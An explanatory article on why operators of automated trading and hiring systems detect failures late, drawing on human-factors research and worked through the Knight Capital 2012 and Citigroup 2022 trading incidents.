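# Over-reliance and slow human recovery when automated trading and hiring systems fail

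## Why people who supervise automated systems miss failures

Automated decision systems are programs that make or recommend decisions people used to make one at a time. Banks, brokers and investment funds use algorithms to choose, size and time their orders to buy and sell securities. Employers use automated hiring systems, with or without machine learning, to score, rank, filter or reject job applicants. A trader, monitoring desk or recruiter remains responsible for the system. Researchers call whoever has this role the operator, a term from industrial control rooms.

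Operators often notice a failure late, misread its cause and take a long time to stop it. A faulty trading algorithm can run up heavy losses within minutes, as happened at the American brokerage Knight Capital in 2012, while a faulty hiring filter can reject suitable people for months as the company seems to run normally. Human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, offers an explanation, but much of it comes from cockpits and process plants and needs some care when applied to trading and hiring.

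### The path of an order and of an application

When a fund manager wants to buy 200,000 shares of a company, the whole request is called the parent order. Sending it to the exchange in one piece would push the price up, so a trader enters it into an execution algorithm with instructions such as finishing by the close and staying under a tenth of the market's volume. The algorithm splits the parent order into child orders of perhaps a few hundred shares each and sends them out over minutes or hours. Before a child order leaves the firm, it passes through automatic checks on size, price and total exposure. Some checks are hard blocks, which stop an order and cannot be overridden by the trader, while others are soft blocks, which are warnings the trader can dismiss. The exchange matches the order with somebody else's and reports the execution, and the firm's software adds it to a running tally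 of positions, profit and loss. The trader mostly watches this tally. Nobody reads the child orders one by one, because there are too many and they go out too fast. In some firms a model also generates the parent order, and people only set limits and watch.

Recruiters who use automated hiring software seldom see the applicants it removes, so they can miss wrong rejections. The software extracts employers, dates and qualifications from each applicant's online form and CV. A filter may then reject everyone who fails a yes-or-no rule, such as holding a required licence. The software ranks the remaining applicants by a score, using either a formula that somebody wrote or a model fitted to past hiring data. The recruiter works down the list from the top until she has enough people to interview, and everyone else receives a standard rejection.

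A trading desk gets feedback from its profit-and-loss figure, although that figure is noisy and sometimes late. Hiring has no equivalent measure to show when a system has rejected an applicant who would have done the job well.

### Out of the loop

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic paper on the difficulty of supervising automated systems. It covers plants and aircraft in which a computer handles normal operation and a person stands by for trouble. Bainbridge observed that designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which is monitoring the system and occasionally stepping in when it fails.

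Bainbridge, citing vigilance experiments going back to 1950, claimed that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Grier and colleagues (2003) point to studies in which monitors rated such tasks as mentally demanding as well as tedious, so the underload and low arousal that psychologists used to blame probably do not explain the decline. Making the operator keep a log does not help much, since, as Bainbridge remarked, people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

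Speed is a second obstacle. A computer applies fully specified rules faster than a person and takes more factors into account, so no operator can check in real time that it is following them correctly. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and a trading position or a shortlist of candidates may look reasonable even when the system is wrong. Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it, so that operators see the trend only once it is beyond control. For example, an execution algorithm might keep meeting its volume target by paying steadily worse prices. She recommended that automatic systems be designed to fail obviously.

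Taking over from a failed system is harder still. Manual skills fade without use, and the operator needs more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong. They may be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from the original fault or from their own clumsy correction. An operator who must act at once also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build one up.

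Researchers now call this the out-of-the-loop problem. People who watch a process instead of performing it lose skill and situation awareness, which is, roughly, knowing what the process is doing, why, and what it will do next. Endsley and Kiris tested this with a navigation task in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). They automated the task with an expert system, a program that derives its advice from coded rules. They varied how much control participants kept, then made the system fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. How much awareness participants lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing, because people who only receive a decision do not work through the material as people who make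 one do. The participants had no other task, so distraction is a poor explanation of the result.

A single experiment on one task is weak evidence, and individual results in this field disagree, so Onnasch and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree rises when the computer does more at a given stage of the work or takes on a later stage. The stages, in order, are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions within each experiment and computed Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1.

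More automation went with better performance while the system worked (an average correlation, tau, of 0.51 over 16 experiments), but with worse performance when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34 over nine). Situation awareness also fell as automation rose (−0.29 over eleven), although four of those experiments found no effect and two found the opposite. Each increase in automation seemed to have some drawback, so a medium level did not avoid the problem. The trade-off was steepest where the computer moved from analysing information to selecting the action. In the six experiments that covered this change, the correlations were 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for manual performance after a breakdown. The second figure is somewhat doubtful because only two of the six experiments measured it.

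Execution algorithms and filters that reject applicants are well past that line, but a program that only extracts qualifications from a CV is not. It would be a mistake, however, to apply the meta-analysis's numbers to trading and hiring systems. Most participants were students, though the pattern did not visibly change in the few experiments with experts. Jamieson and Skraaning call the meta-analysis's selection criteria reasonable but doubt that anyone can use such data to predict performance in a complex workplace, where behaviour emerges from many interacting parts. They would rather derive design principles from observing complex settings.

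In the breakdowns behind the −0.34, the automation stopped helping entirely and people had to resume the task. But a trading or hiring system that fails usually keeps running and producing output that looks normal. The meta-analysis is therefore better evidence about what operators can do once they know of a failure than about whether they will find out. Researchers have since tested recruiters and traders on the second question.

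### Over-reliance, bias and complacency

Over-reliance means following or trusting an automated system more than its reliability warrants. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, called this misuse and said it can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. Each of these problems has its own narrower term, but writers on the subject often fail to distinguish the two.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation, or to miss a problem the system does not flag, despite contrary evidence. A recruiter who reads an excellent CV but moves on because it scored 31 out of 100 may be showing automation bias. Automation complacency is checking an automated system less often than its failure rate and the stakes warrant. A recruiter who never opens the file of rejected applicants may be complacent, and she never sees evidence that contradicts the system's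 decisions.

The line between complacency and automation bias is not entirely firm. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, distinguish them by the type of machine error. Wrong advice triggers automation bias, and missing advice reveals complacency. Under the definitions used here, missing advice can expose either one, complacency if the operator failed to look and automation bias if she looked but discounted what she saw. The difference matters for remedies because requiring a recruiter to open more files may correct a failure to look but do nothing to stop her from discounting what she finds.

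Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias and linked both to attention. They found that complacency occurs when an operator has several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Most trading desks and nearly all recruiters work under these conditions. This suggests that complacency is more a way of dividing limited time than a personal failing.

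### How rare is too rare?

Moray and Inagaki (2000) objected to the concept of complacency itself. "To claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator", they wrote, as quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, but the fault may lie in the system's design. Monitoring a machine that almost never fails takes attention away from other tasks. Checking it rarely can therefore be rational, even though an operator who does so will notice some failures late.

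A small calculation shows what the objection does and does not excuse. Say that one check costs c, that the system fails on average λ times an hour, and that an unnoticed failure costs h an hour. An operator who checks every T hours pays c/T an hour for checking. A failure starts, on average, halfway between two checks and so runs unnoticed for T/2 hours, which makes the expected loss λhT/2 an hour. The sum of the two is smallest when

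T = √(2c / λh).

Take a check that costs $10 of somebody's time and a system that fails once in 1,000 hours. If an unnoticed failure costs $1,000 an hour, the best interval is about four and a half hours. If it costs $10 million an hour, the best interval is under three minutes. The system is equally reliable in both cases. An operator who looks in twice a day is behaving sensibly in the first and recklessly in the second, and "it hardly ever fails" is no defence on its own. (The formula also assumes that every check reveals the fault, which is generous.)

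*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes a benchmark for how people should check automation in a flight simulation where a computer handles one of several tasks. In that model, the best checking strategy is the same however reliable the automation is. Participants in earlier experiments who had constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the benchmark, but they became more efficient over time. This improvement is hard to reconcile with the usual explanation that people neglect monitoring after automation has performed well for a long time.

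To judge whether reliance is excessive, we need to measure how often the system fails, how much harm an undetected failure does per minute, what resources a check takes (including time away from other work), how likely a check is to reveal the fault, and how often the operator checks. For hiring software, the failure rate is usually unknown. An employer can estimate it only by having people review a sample of rejected applicants. Without such a review, the employer can't tell whether its recruiters trust the software too much or too little.

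The safety consultant Gemma Innes-Jones, whose work Aerossurance discusses, proposes that instead of talking about complacency, we ask whether the person perceived the risk and, if so, why they accepted it. This seems an improvement because the two problems have different remedies. A trader who thinks failures are ten times rarer than they are needs better information, while one who knows the true rate but has too many screens to watch needs fewer screens.

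### Alarms that operators learn to ignore

Bainbridge concluded that if people cannot watch for rare events, machines must do it for them, but warned that too many flashing red lights will confuse the operator.

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 5 are wrong. An alarm catches 90% of the errors but also fires on 5% of the correct outputs. On average, it fires on 4.5 errors and about 50 correct outputs, so about one alarm in twelve is real. An operator who dismisses every alarm unread will be right about eleven times out of twelve. If each alarm takes five minutes to investigate, an operator who checks them all spends about an hour for each real error found.

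Making the alarm more sensitive would barely improve its credibility, because even an alarm that caught all 5 errors would be right only one time in eleven. Cutting false alarms from 5% of correct outputs to 1% would leave about 14 alarms, nearly a third of them real, which gives an operator a reason to check them. The rarer errors are, the larger the share of alarms that are false, so a more reliable system needs a more discriminating alarm to stay as credible.

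The absence of an alarm, on the other hand, is very informative. The roughly 946 outputs that trigger no alarm contain half an error on average, or about one error per 1,900 outputs. An operator who assumes an output is correct when no alarm sounds is therefore nearly always right, provided that the alarm works. In many workplaces, nobody notices when it doesn't, which is the problem Bainbridge raised.

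### Recovery time and harm

Recovery time runs from the start of a failure until its harm stops, and it has three parts. Detection ends when somebody realises that something is wrong, diagnosis ends when they know enough about the cause to choose a response, and intervention ends when the response has taken effect. In its slides on automation, SA Technologies, Endsley's firm, also distinguishes detecting a failure from understanding the system's state. The accidents it lists include the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg, in which the crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. If so, the autopilot was following its instruction, and there was no malfunction for an alarm to detect.

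The three parts need not come in that order. Bainbridge argued that a system should shut itself down if stopping is simple and cheap. If the process can safely run for several more minutes, a person has time to diagnose the problem and stop it by hand. Failures that unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. Trading firms have a kill switch, a control that immediately cancels a system's open orders or disconnects it from the market. But using it can leave the firm with half of a trade, so an operator may wait until he has a diagnosis. If he knows he may stop the system before diagnosing the failure, diagnosis no longer adds to the recovery time.

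A rough formula shows what that is worth:

harm = wrong decisions per minute × harm per decision × recovery time.

Suppose a faulty trading algorithm sends 300 wrong child orders a minute, at an average loss of $40 each. If detection takes 18 minutes, diagnosis 10 and intervention 2, the loss is $360,000. Stopping the algorithm before diagnosing the fault cuts the loss to $240,000. Now suppose a hiring filter wrongly rejects 40 people each working day, or one every twelve minutes. That rate would alarm nobody on a trading floor, but over six months, or about 125 working days, it adds up to 5,000 people.

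The formula assumes that harm per decision is constant, so it fails when that assumption is badly wrong. Trading losses often grow faster than in proportion to time. If an algorithm keeps buying unwanted shares while the price falls steadily, each minute adds shares and deepens the loss on those already bought. The total loss grows with the square of the recovery time, so doubling the delay quadruples the loss, and the last ten minutes of a thirty-minute failure account for more than half of the damage.

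The formula also fails for irreversible decisions. A firm that has stopped its trading algorithm can usually sell the unwanted shares, at a cost, but an employer that has switched off its hiring filter cannot give a rejected applicant a job that somebody else now holds. The harm of a wrong rejection is small while the vacancy stays open, because a recruiter can still put the applicant back on the list, but it jumps when the employer fills the post. After that, the employer can no longer undo the harm and can only offer compensation or a chance at another job.

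## Knight Capital, 2012: forty-five minutes of unintended orders

Knight Capital was a brokerage in Jersey City that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, while filling 212 small orders from retail customers, one of its systems sent millions of orders to the market in about 45 minutes. These resulted in 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In the other 74, it had sold short about $3.15 billion of shares, which it did not own and would have to buy back. Knight lost over $460 million.

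Most of what outsiders know about the incident comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. The order gives hardly any clock times, so a timeline has to rely on press reports from August 2012, some of them based on unnamed sources.

### The code on the eighth server

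SMARS, the order router that failed, received parent orders from other parts of Knight's platform and sent child orders to exchanges and other venues to fill them. In July 2012 Knight rewrote some of its code so that customers could use the Retail Liquidity Program, a New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) scheme for individual investors' orders that was due to open on 1 August. The SEC had approved the scheme only on 3 July, which left Knight less than a month to prepare. The exchange had already changed its trading rules 35 times that year, according to Fortune's *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes* (2012), and trading firms had to keep updating their systems to comply. Haste is a plausible part of the background, but no source shows that it caused the failure.

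Knight intended the new code to replace an old function called Power Peg, which it had stopped using in 2003 but never removed from the router. The programmers also reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A flag is a yes-or-no marker on an order that determines which code handles it. Setting this one to "yes" would now start the retail function on servers with the new code, but would start Power Peg on any server that still had the old code.

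Power Peg originally had a counter that added up the shares as executions came back from the market. Once the total matched the parent order, the router stopped sending child orders. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to an earlier point in the router's code so that another application could use it, but the move disabled the counter in Power Peg. Knight did not retest Power Peg, and the defect remained for seven years.

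Starting on 27 July 2012, Knight installed the new code on a few of SMARS's eight servers at a time. A technician missed one server. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. Staged installation, which usually helps a firm catch a fault while it is small, probably could not have exposed the missed server, because customers had no reason to send orders for the new scheme until it opened.

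If an order for 500 shares arrived at the eighth server with the flag set to "yes", Power Peg would send out child orders for 100 shares each. After five executions the parent order would be full, and the counter should have ended the process. Without a working counter, Power Peg would keep sending child orders in rapid sequence. Another part of Knight's platform recorded that the parent orders were full, but that information never reached the router. On average, each of the 212 parent orders produced nearly 19,000 executions of about 100 shares each.

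### What the staff could see

Some customers had sent orders for the new scheme to trade before the market opened. From about 8:01 a.m., these orders triggered automatic emails from an internal system to a group of staff. The emails referred to SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". The system had sent 97 of them by the 9:30 open. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they came in. Nobody acted on them before the open or used them to diagnose the problem afterwards.

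In Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), John Allspaw, a web-operations engineer, advised against treating the 97 ignored warnings as damning. He asked whether the system had sent such emails before, whether the recipients trusted them, and whether they contained enough for an engineer to act on. If the group received dozens of harmless rejection notices every morning, ignoring them was a sensible habit, as it is with any alarm that is usually false. The wording can't have helped either, since anyone who remembered Power Peg would have expected it to be disabled. On the known facts, this looks more like bad design than inattention, because the only message that named the fault went out through a channel that staff did not monitor.

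Soon after trading began, senior employees noticed a large volume of positions building up in what Knight called the 33 Account. This account held executions that Knight's systems could not match to the unfilled part of any parent order, such as Power Peg's surplus executions. But it also collected positions from other sources, so staff could not quickly tell what the new ones were or where they came from.

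The firm's main risk-monitoring tool, PMON, tallied positions after trades had happened. It raised no automatic alarms about the firm's exposure and did not display the limits for each account, so the person watching had to know them already. It also lagged when volume was high, and its reports that morning were inaccurate. The market-data company Nanex, quoted in *Nanex: Speed Kills* (2012), reported that from 9:30 its monitoring software raised alarms on hundreds of stock symbols, and that several stocks sustained more than 100 trades a second.

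In the minutes after the open, some Knight employees and NYSE officials sent alarmed messages to Knight's managers, according to Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced in *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown*. The exchange first called at about 9:35, according to a press report quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012). The report's unnamed sources said the exchange had to call several times before the decision to shut the firm off, so it is unclear who finally stopped the orders.

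If these reports are right, staff took around five minutes of the 45 to detect the problem. That is slow for a trading system, but even instant detection would have left about 40 minutes of failure. During that time, staff lacked an accurate idea of how bad the problem was, a way to trace it, and a rule for what to do in the meantime.

### Forty minutes of diagnosis

Knight left the work mainly to its technology team, which searched for the fault while SMARS stayed connected to the market. Staff looked through eight sets of software before they found the cause, according to two people cited in Bloomberg News' *Knight Trading Loss Linked To Dormant Software*. (This may refer to the eight servers.)

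During the search, staff uninstalled the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Allspaw pointed out on Kitchen Soap that going back to the last working version is an ordinary response when trouble follows an update. But the old version had been harmless only because no orders carried the flag. Customers were now sending flagged orders, which activated Power Peg on those seven servers too. If the router spread its orders evenly, the rollback raised the share of flagged orders that activated Power Peg from one in eight to all of them. The rollback would have been safe only if Knight had also stopped accepting orders for the new scheme.

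The SEC's order does not give the time of the rollback. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues report a New York Times analysis of NYSE trading, in which volume across all stocks was 12% above its recent average in the first minute and 116% above it by the third. Volume peaked at six times the average at 9:58, then fell sharply and was near normal at 10:15. A rollback shortly before 9:58 would fit this pattern, as would a rush of other traders taking the other side of Knight's orders, and the two cannot be distinguished from the totals alone.

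Former traders were baffled that nobody had disconnected the router. David Lauer, who had worked at a high-speed trading firm, told the newspaper that even a delay of a minute or two would have surprised him. Howard Tai of the research company Aite Group said that every firm he had worked for had an automatic kill switch. It is unclear whether Knight had a switch that nobody used or no suitable switch at all. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff through a serious incident and, in particular, no clear guidance for technology staff on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

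Without such guidance, somebody had to decide on the spot to interrupt the business of a firm that handled a tenth of the market. Clearfield, Tilcsik and Berman argue in *Preventing Crashes* that regulation made this harder. Firms that make markets in a stock must quote prices for it continuously, so they may be reluctant to stop trading when they only suspect a fault. This is a reasonable point about incentives, but they offer no evidence that this requirement influenced anyone at Knight.

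Allspaw (2019) compared Knight with the NYSE, which found a fault in its systems in July 2015 and halted trading for about three hours. He calls the halt a sacrifice decision, one that accepts a certain loss now to avoid a possibly worse one. Commentators had attacked Knight for not stopping, and some then attacked the exchange for stopping over a minor glitch. Allspaw concludes that such criticism comes easily to people who already know the outcome. He is right about the critics, but the comparison does little to excuse the delay at Knight. Waiting was unusually expensive there, at an average of about $10 million for every minute the router ran, and senior staff could see positions piling up that nobody could explain.

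Knight left the router running while it looked for the cause. By a rough calculation, a rule to disconnect first and diagnose later might have saved it about $400 million. If the loss built up evenly and Knight had cut off the router at 9:36, a minute after the exchange's reported call, the six minutes of failure would have cost about $61 million.

### Undoing the trades

Knight could repair very little of the damage. The exchange reviewed about 140 stocks but cancelled only trades at prices 30% or more away from the opening level, which applied to just six of them, Bloomberg News reported. Shares in Wizzard Software, an extreme case, jumped above $14 after closing at $3.50 the night before. Goldman Sachs agreed to buy Knight's accumulated shares at a discount.

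Knight first estimated its loss at $440 million, more than its revenue of $289 million in the previous quarter (The New York Times, *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million*, 2012). On 6 August, a group of investors rescued the firm with $400 million in exchange for most of the company. By October, Knight put the loss at $461.1 million, according to Wagner (2012) in *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*. It took a further charge of $143 million for the harm to its brand and competitive position.

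Most of Knight's loss came from the positions it was left holding, at prices that its own orders had moved. It may well also have lost money by repeatedly buying and reselling shares, as an early theory held. The International Business Times reported Nanex's suggestion that the algorithm kept buying at sellers' asking price and selling at buyers' lower bid, about 40 times a second in the shares of the energy company Exelon. But even if Knight had traded all 397 million shares in such pairs of purchases and sales, and had lost a generous ten cents a share on each pair, the total would have been only about $20 million.

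The incident also cost other investors money. Bogousslavsky, Collin-Dufresne and Saglam (2015) found in *Slow-Moving Capital and Execution Costs* that stocks in which Knight built up large long positions rose by about 4% during the incident, while those it sold short fell by about as much. Prices returned to normal within a day, but trading costs for institutions such as pension funds stayed significantly higher for more than a week.

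### A $2 million limit with no brake

Knight had set a gross position limit of $2 million on the 33 Account, where the unwanted positions showed up, but had not connected the limit to any control that could stop orders. A gross position adds long and short positions together instead of letting them cancel out. By the end, the unwanted positions were $3.5 billion long and $3.15 billion short, a gross position of $6.65 billion, or 3,325 times the limit.

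If the position built up evenly over 45 minutes, or 2,700 seconds, it grew by

$6.65 billion / 2,700 seconds ≈ $2.46 million per second,

and it passed $2 million after 0.8 seconds, or in about one second.

This calculation makes some simplifications. It treats the 33 Account as empty at the open and assumes that all the unwanted positions ended up there. It counts only what Knight held at the end, so it ignores shares that the router bought and then sold again along the way. It also assumes a steady pace, whereas the volume figures suggest a slower start. If the pace had instead risen steadily from zero, the position would have grown with the square of time and passed the limit after

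2,700 × √(2 / 6,650) ≈ 47 seconds.

Either way, the account was over its limit before anyone could reasonably have read a screen, understood it and acted.

By the same arithmetic, the lack of an automatic stop was probably a worse design fault than the missing limit on PMON's display. If the position grew at an even pace, the account held about $148 million after one minute, 74 times its $2 million limit. Anyone watching could see that this was abnormal without being shown the limit, so displaying it would probably have saved little. An automatic stop would have saved nearly everything. If it had taken effect ten seconds after the account passed its limit, Knight would have been left with about $27 million of unwanted positions. Knight eventually lost about 7% of its gross position, and a 7% loss on $27 million is less than $2 million.

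Even with a limit of $200 million, a hundred times higher than $2 million, an automatic block would have stopped the router in under a minute and a half. A hard block at $2 million may have been too tight for a large broker. If the account often went over that amount on ordinary days, the block would have kept interrupting good orders, and staff would soon have raised the limit or turned off the block.

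Knight already had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies in one of its trading groups, triggered when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. It also had several checks for erroneous orders, but these ran before orders reached SMARS, so they could not catch a fault inside it. A cap on order prices did apply to SMARS, but it did not cover opening-auction orders that arrived before the open, including the 212 orders. The SEC pointed out that Knight could have compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Under such a check, a router that has bought 5,000 shares on an order for 500 should stop, even if nobody yet knows what went wrong.

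### Was it one technician's mistake?

Knight Capital would not have lost $460 million that morning if a technician had remembered to copy the code to all eight servers, but people settle on this kind of explanation too easily. Moore, Morris and Sim (1998) argue in *Counterfactual Thinking About Accidents and the Human Error Fallacy* that people explain an accident by imagining a small change that would have prevented it. This leads decision makers to blame human error and to replace or correct employees when they should change the technology or the organisation.

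The technician's omission was necessary for the disaster, but so were several earlier decisions that other people made. If the programmers had chosen a new flag instead of reusing an old one, nothing would have activated Power Peg, even on the server the technician missed. If somebody had retested the function in 2005 and repaired the counter, Power Peg would still have started up on 1 August, but it would have stopped as soon as each parent order was full. If Knight had deleted the unused code at any time in the previous nine years, there would have been nothing to activate.

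The story also doesn't explain what happened on the other seven servers. The technician had installed the new code on them correctly, and they ran Power Peg only because colleagues removed that code.

Inattention played a fairly modest part in the failure. One person overlooked a server, as people doing repetitive work sometimes do, and a group of people did not read emails that nobody had told them to treat as alarms. The other failures were in design. Knight left dead code where live orders could trigger it, had no second check on installations, collected unexplained positions in a mixed account, relied on a monitor without alarms, and set a limit that stopped nothing. The SEC thought that a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the incident. That check would have been worth the small effort, but the router could still have sent unlimited orders whenever some other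 fault arose.

Allspaw goes further and argues on Kitchen Soap that the order cannot explain the accident at all. A regulator compares what a firm did with what the rules require, and a list of things people failed to do does not explain why their actions made sense to them. He would want to know, for instance, what made the technician confident that all eight servers had the new code. A reader signing as JC replied that this was irrelevant because the SEC had prescribed the necessary controls years before the accident.

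Each of them is right about a different part of the case. The charge of hindsight is strong for the technician, the emails and the rollback, but much weaker for the missing automatic stop, since the SEC's Market Access Rule of 2010 already required brokers to have controls that prevent orders beyond a preset capital threshold. Firms did have to work out the details themselves, and WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* notes that the SEC had issued no formal guidance on the rule. But Knight had no control set up to stop a firm-wide exposure of $6.65 billion, which falls short of the rule under any reading of "threshold".

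### The earlier loss and the narrow repairs

Knight had received a warning ten months earlier. In October 2011, it ran a weekend disaster-recovery test using test data. On Monday morning, its Lead Market Making desk, which quoted prices at which Knight would buy and sell, mistakenly kept using that data to generate automated quotes, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million.

Knight responded by restricting the system to market hours, making it stop quoting after an execution, and adding a check of the test data to its disaster-recovery checklist. These were sensible repairs to that system, and the second was the kind of automatic stop that SMARS lacked. But Knight did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders for other reasons, and it created no general way to detect that a system was running on stale data.

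The firm's formal reviews had a similar gap. When Knight assessed its controls in 2011, staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. Neither that assessment nor the periodic reviews that followed covered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. If anyone at Knight was complacent, it was more likely the reviewers than the people at the screens on 1 August. When the SEC (2013) announced the settlement, its enforcement official Daniel Hawke said that brokers must ask what would happen if each component failed and what would limit the harm.

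Clearfield and colleagues worry that enforcement encourages the same narrowness. A firm that reads an order against a competitor may fix the particular faults listed, to stay out of trouble, without considering the safety of its systems as a whole. They would prefer independent investigations with no disciplinary consequences, like those the National Transportation Safety Board conducts after American air crashes. The Knight settlement was broader than their criticism suggests. It imposed a $12 million penalty and required the firm to hire an independent consultant to review its software development, order routers, capital thresholds and incident response. But the consultant was to report to Knight and the SEC's staff, and the order did not provide for sharing the findings with other brokers.

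## Citigroup, 2022: 711 warnings and a mistaken basket of shares

Knight had no automatic control that could stop its router. Ten years later, Citigroup's London brokerage had hard blocks, soft blocks, a final confirmation screen, automatic suspensions and two teams watching orders as they ran. On 2 May 2022, one of its traders meant to sell $58 million of European shares but created a $444 billion basket. The controls stopped most of it, but the firm still sold $1.4 billion of shares in 13 countries and lost $48 million before the trader cancelled the order, about fourteen minutes after selling began.

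Two British regulators investigated the firm and fined it a total of about £61.6 million. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how firms behave, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises their financial soundness. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) give the times of several steps to the second, which the SEC's order on Knight did not. According to the FCA, the firm did not dispute the findings and settled.

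### A check that repeated the mistake

The trader, whom the PRA describes as experienced, worked on the Delta 1 desk, which sells clients products that track share prices and trades the underlying shares to offset its own risk. That morning a client had asked to sell 24,800 futures on the MSCI World, an index of shares from many countries. Buying the futures would expose Citi to a fall in those shares, so the trader planned to start by selling $58 million of European shares. It was a bank holiday in Britain, but the continental exchanges were open.

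A spreadsheet tool that traders could use to build such baskets was down, so at 08:54 London time the trader went straight into the desk's order system, PTE, and picked a ready-made index of European shares outside Britain. PTE had one box for a basket's value in dollars and another for its quantity in index units, and traders could use either. The trader typed 58 million into the quantity box. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion, over 7,600 times the intended amount.

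The trader did check the size before going on, but looked at only one field, which normally multiplies the quantity by the index's price at the previous day's close. The price came from an outside data feed, and the feed was unavailable. PTE substituted −1 for the missing price, and the field showed

58,000,000 × (−1) = −58,000,000.

The trader expected to see this number, and a minus sign may have looked natural on a sale. With a working feed, the field would have shown about $444 billion.

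With no price available, this check could not have caught the error. The software would have returned any number typed into the quantity box with a minus sign, so the trader was comparing the entry with itself. Programmers often use −1 to mark a missing value, which is harmless as long as the screen shows a blank or an error. Here the software used the −1 in a calculation and displayed a plausible result. Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should fail in obvious ways applies to a single field on a screen as much as to a whole plant.

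The FCA points out that other fields on the same screen showed the correct total, so the trader could have caught the mistake by looking at any of them. The trader relied too much on one field of a display, rather than on a trading algorithm. That habit would have been easy to acquire if the field had been right on every ordinary day.

### One button for 711 warnings

At 08:56 a box headed "Trade Limit Warning" appeared. It held 711 messages but showed only the first 18, and the trader had to scroll to see the rest, 18 at a time. Reading the whole list at two seconds a line would have taken nearly 24 minutes. The box had two buttons, one to override all the soft warnings and one to cancel the whole basket. The trader overrode the warnings without scrolling down.

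According to the PRA, 65 of the messages reported hard blocks, and the other 646 were soft warnings. Most of the soft warnings concerned single orders worth more than $50 million, or larger than 30% of the shares normally traded in a day. Nearly all of these warnings must have been correct, but they reported one mistake hundreds of times, share by share, so the trader had to work out what the shares had in common.

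The most useful of the 711 warnings should have shown the basket's total value. A soft block applied to any basket worth more than $100 million, and this basket triggered it. But the warning needed the same kind of market data that was missing from the value field, so it gave no figure and instead read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". ("Wave notional" is the total value of a basket.) The message was also at the bottom of the list, where hardly anybody would have read it.

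The intended basket should have set off no warnings about value. It was worth $58 million across 349 shares, or about $166,000 each, and a single order would have had to take up 86% of the basket to reach the $50 million limit. The warning box should therefore have been a strong sign of trouble, but it also appeared for more trivial reasons. In November 2020 another Delta 1 trade went slightly wrong after a faulty software update, and the trader closed a warning in the same kind of box. According to the PRA, that trader told the firm that the box came up often because of problems with market data and price limits. One trader's account does not establish how often the warnings were false, but it suggests that the desk had learned to dismiss them, as operators do when most alarms are false. The box also looked much the same with 20 trivial messages as with 711 serious ones unless someone scrolled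 through the list.

The regulators rightly criticise the firm for letting traders override the warnings without reading them. But making traders scroll through forty screenfuls would have been a poor remedy, since people can scroll without reading. A single line showing the basket's value beside the $100 million limit would have been more informative than the 711 messages. The firm could also have required the trader to retype that value before continuing, which is harder to do without noticing the number.

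After the trader overrode the warnings, a short "Final Trade Confirmation" box clearly showed the number of remaining orders, 291, and their total value, about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK", even though the value was more than 3,000 times too large. This is the best evidence against blaming the long list of warnings alone. The trader had already seen a number that seemed to confirm the trade and had just dismissed one box, so the second may have felt like a formality.

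### From $444 billion to $1.4 billion

The remaining orders went to CitiSmart, the firm's algorithmic trading system. It treated each stock as a parent order and split it into child orders using a volume-weighted average price (VWAP) algorithm, which spreads an order over the day to match the usual pattern of trading. The table shows how much of the basket reached each stage in both systems. Values are rounded, and the amount sold is part of the orders counted in the two rows above it.

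| What happened | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader created the basket in PTE | 349 | $444bn |
| PTE's hard blocks stopped | 58 | $248bn |
| CitiSmart refused, because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7bn |
| CitiSmart suspended after they had begun to trade | 242 | $163bn |
| Remained free to trade until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6bn |
| Algorithm sold | parts of 283 | $1.4bn |

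The algorithm worked as the firm expected, and its slow selling greatly limited the damage. It received an order for $189 billion but never placed the full amount on the market at once. If it had sold that amount evenly over the remaining seven and a half hours of trading, it would have sold nearly $6 billion in the first fourteen minutes. The suspensions probably explain much of the gap between that figure and the $1.4 billion actually sold. If the trader had picked a method that sold everything immediately, the loss could have been far larger.

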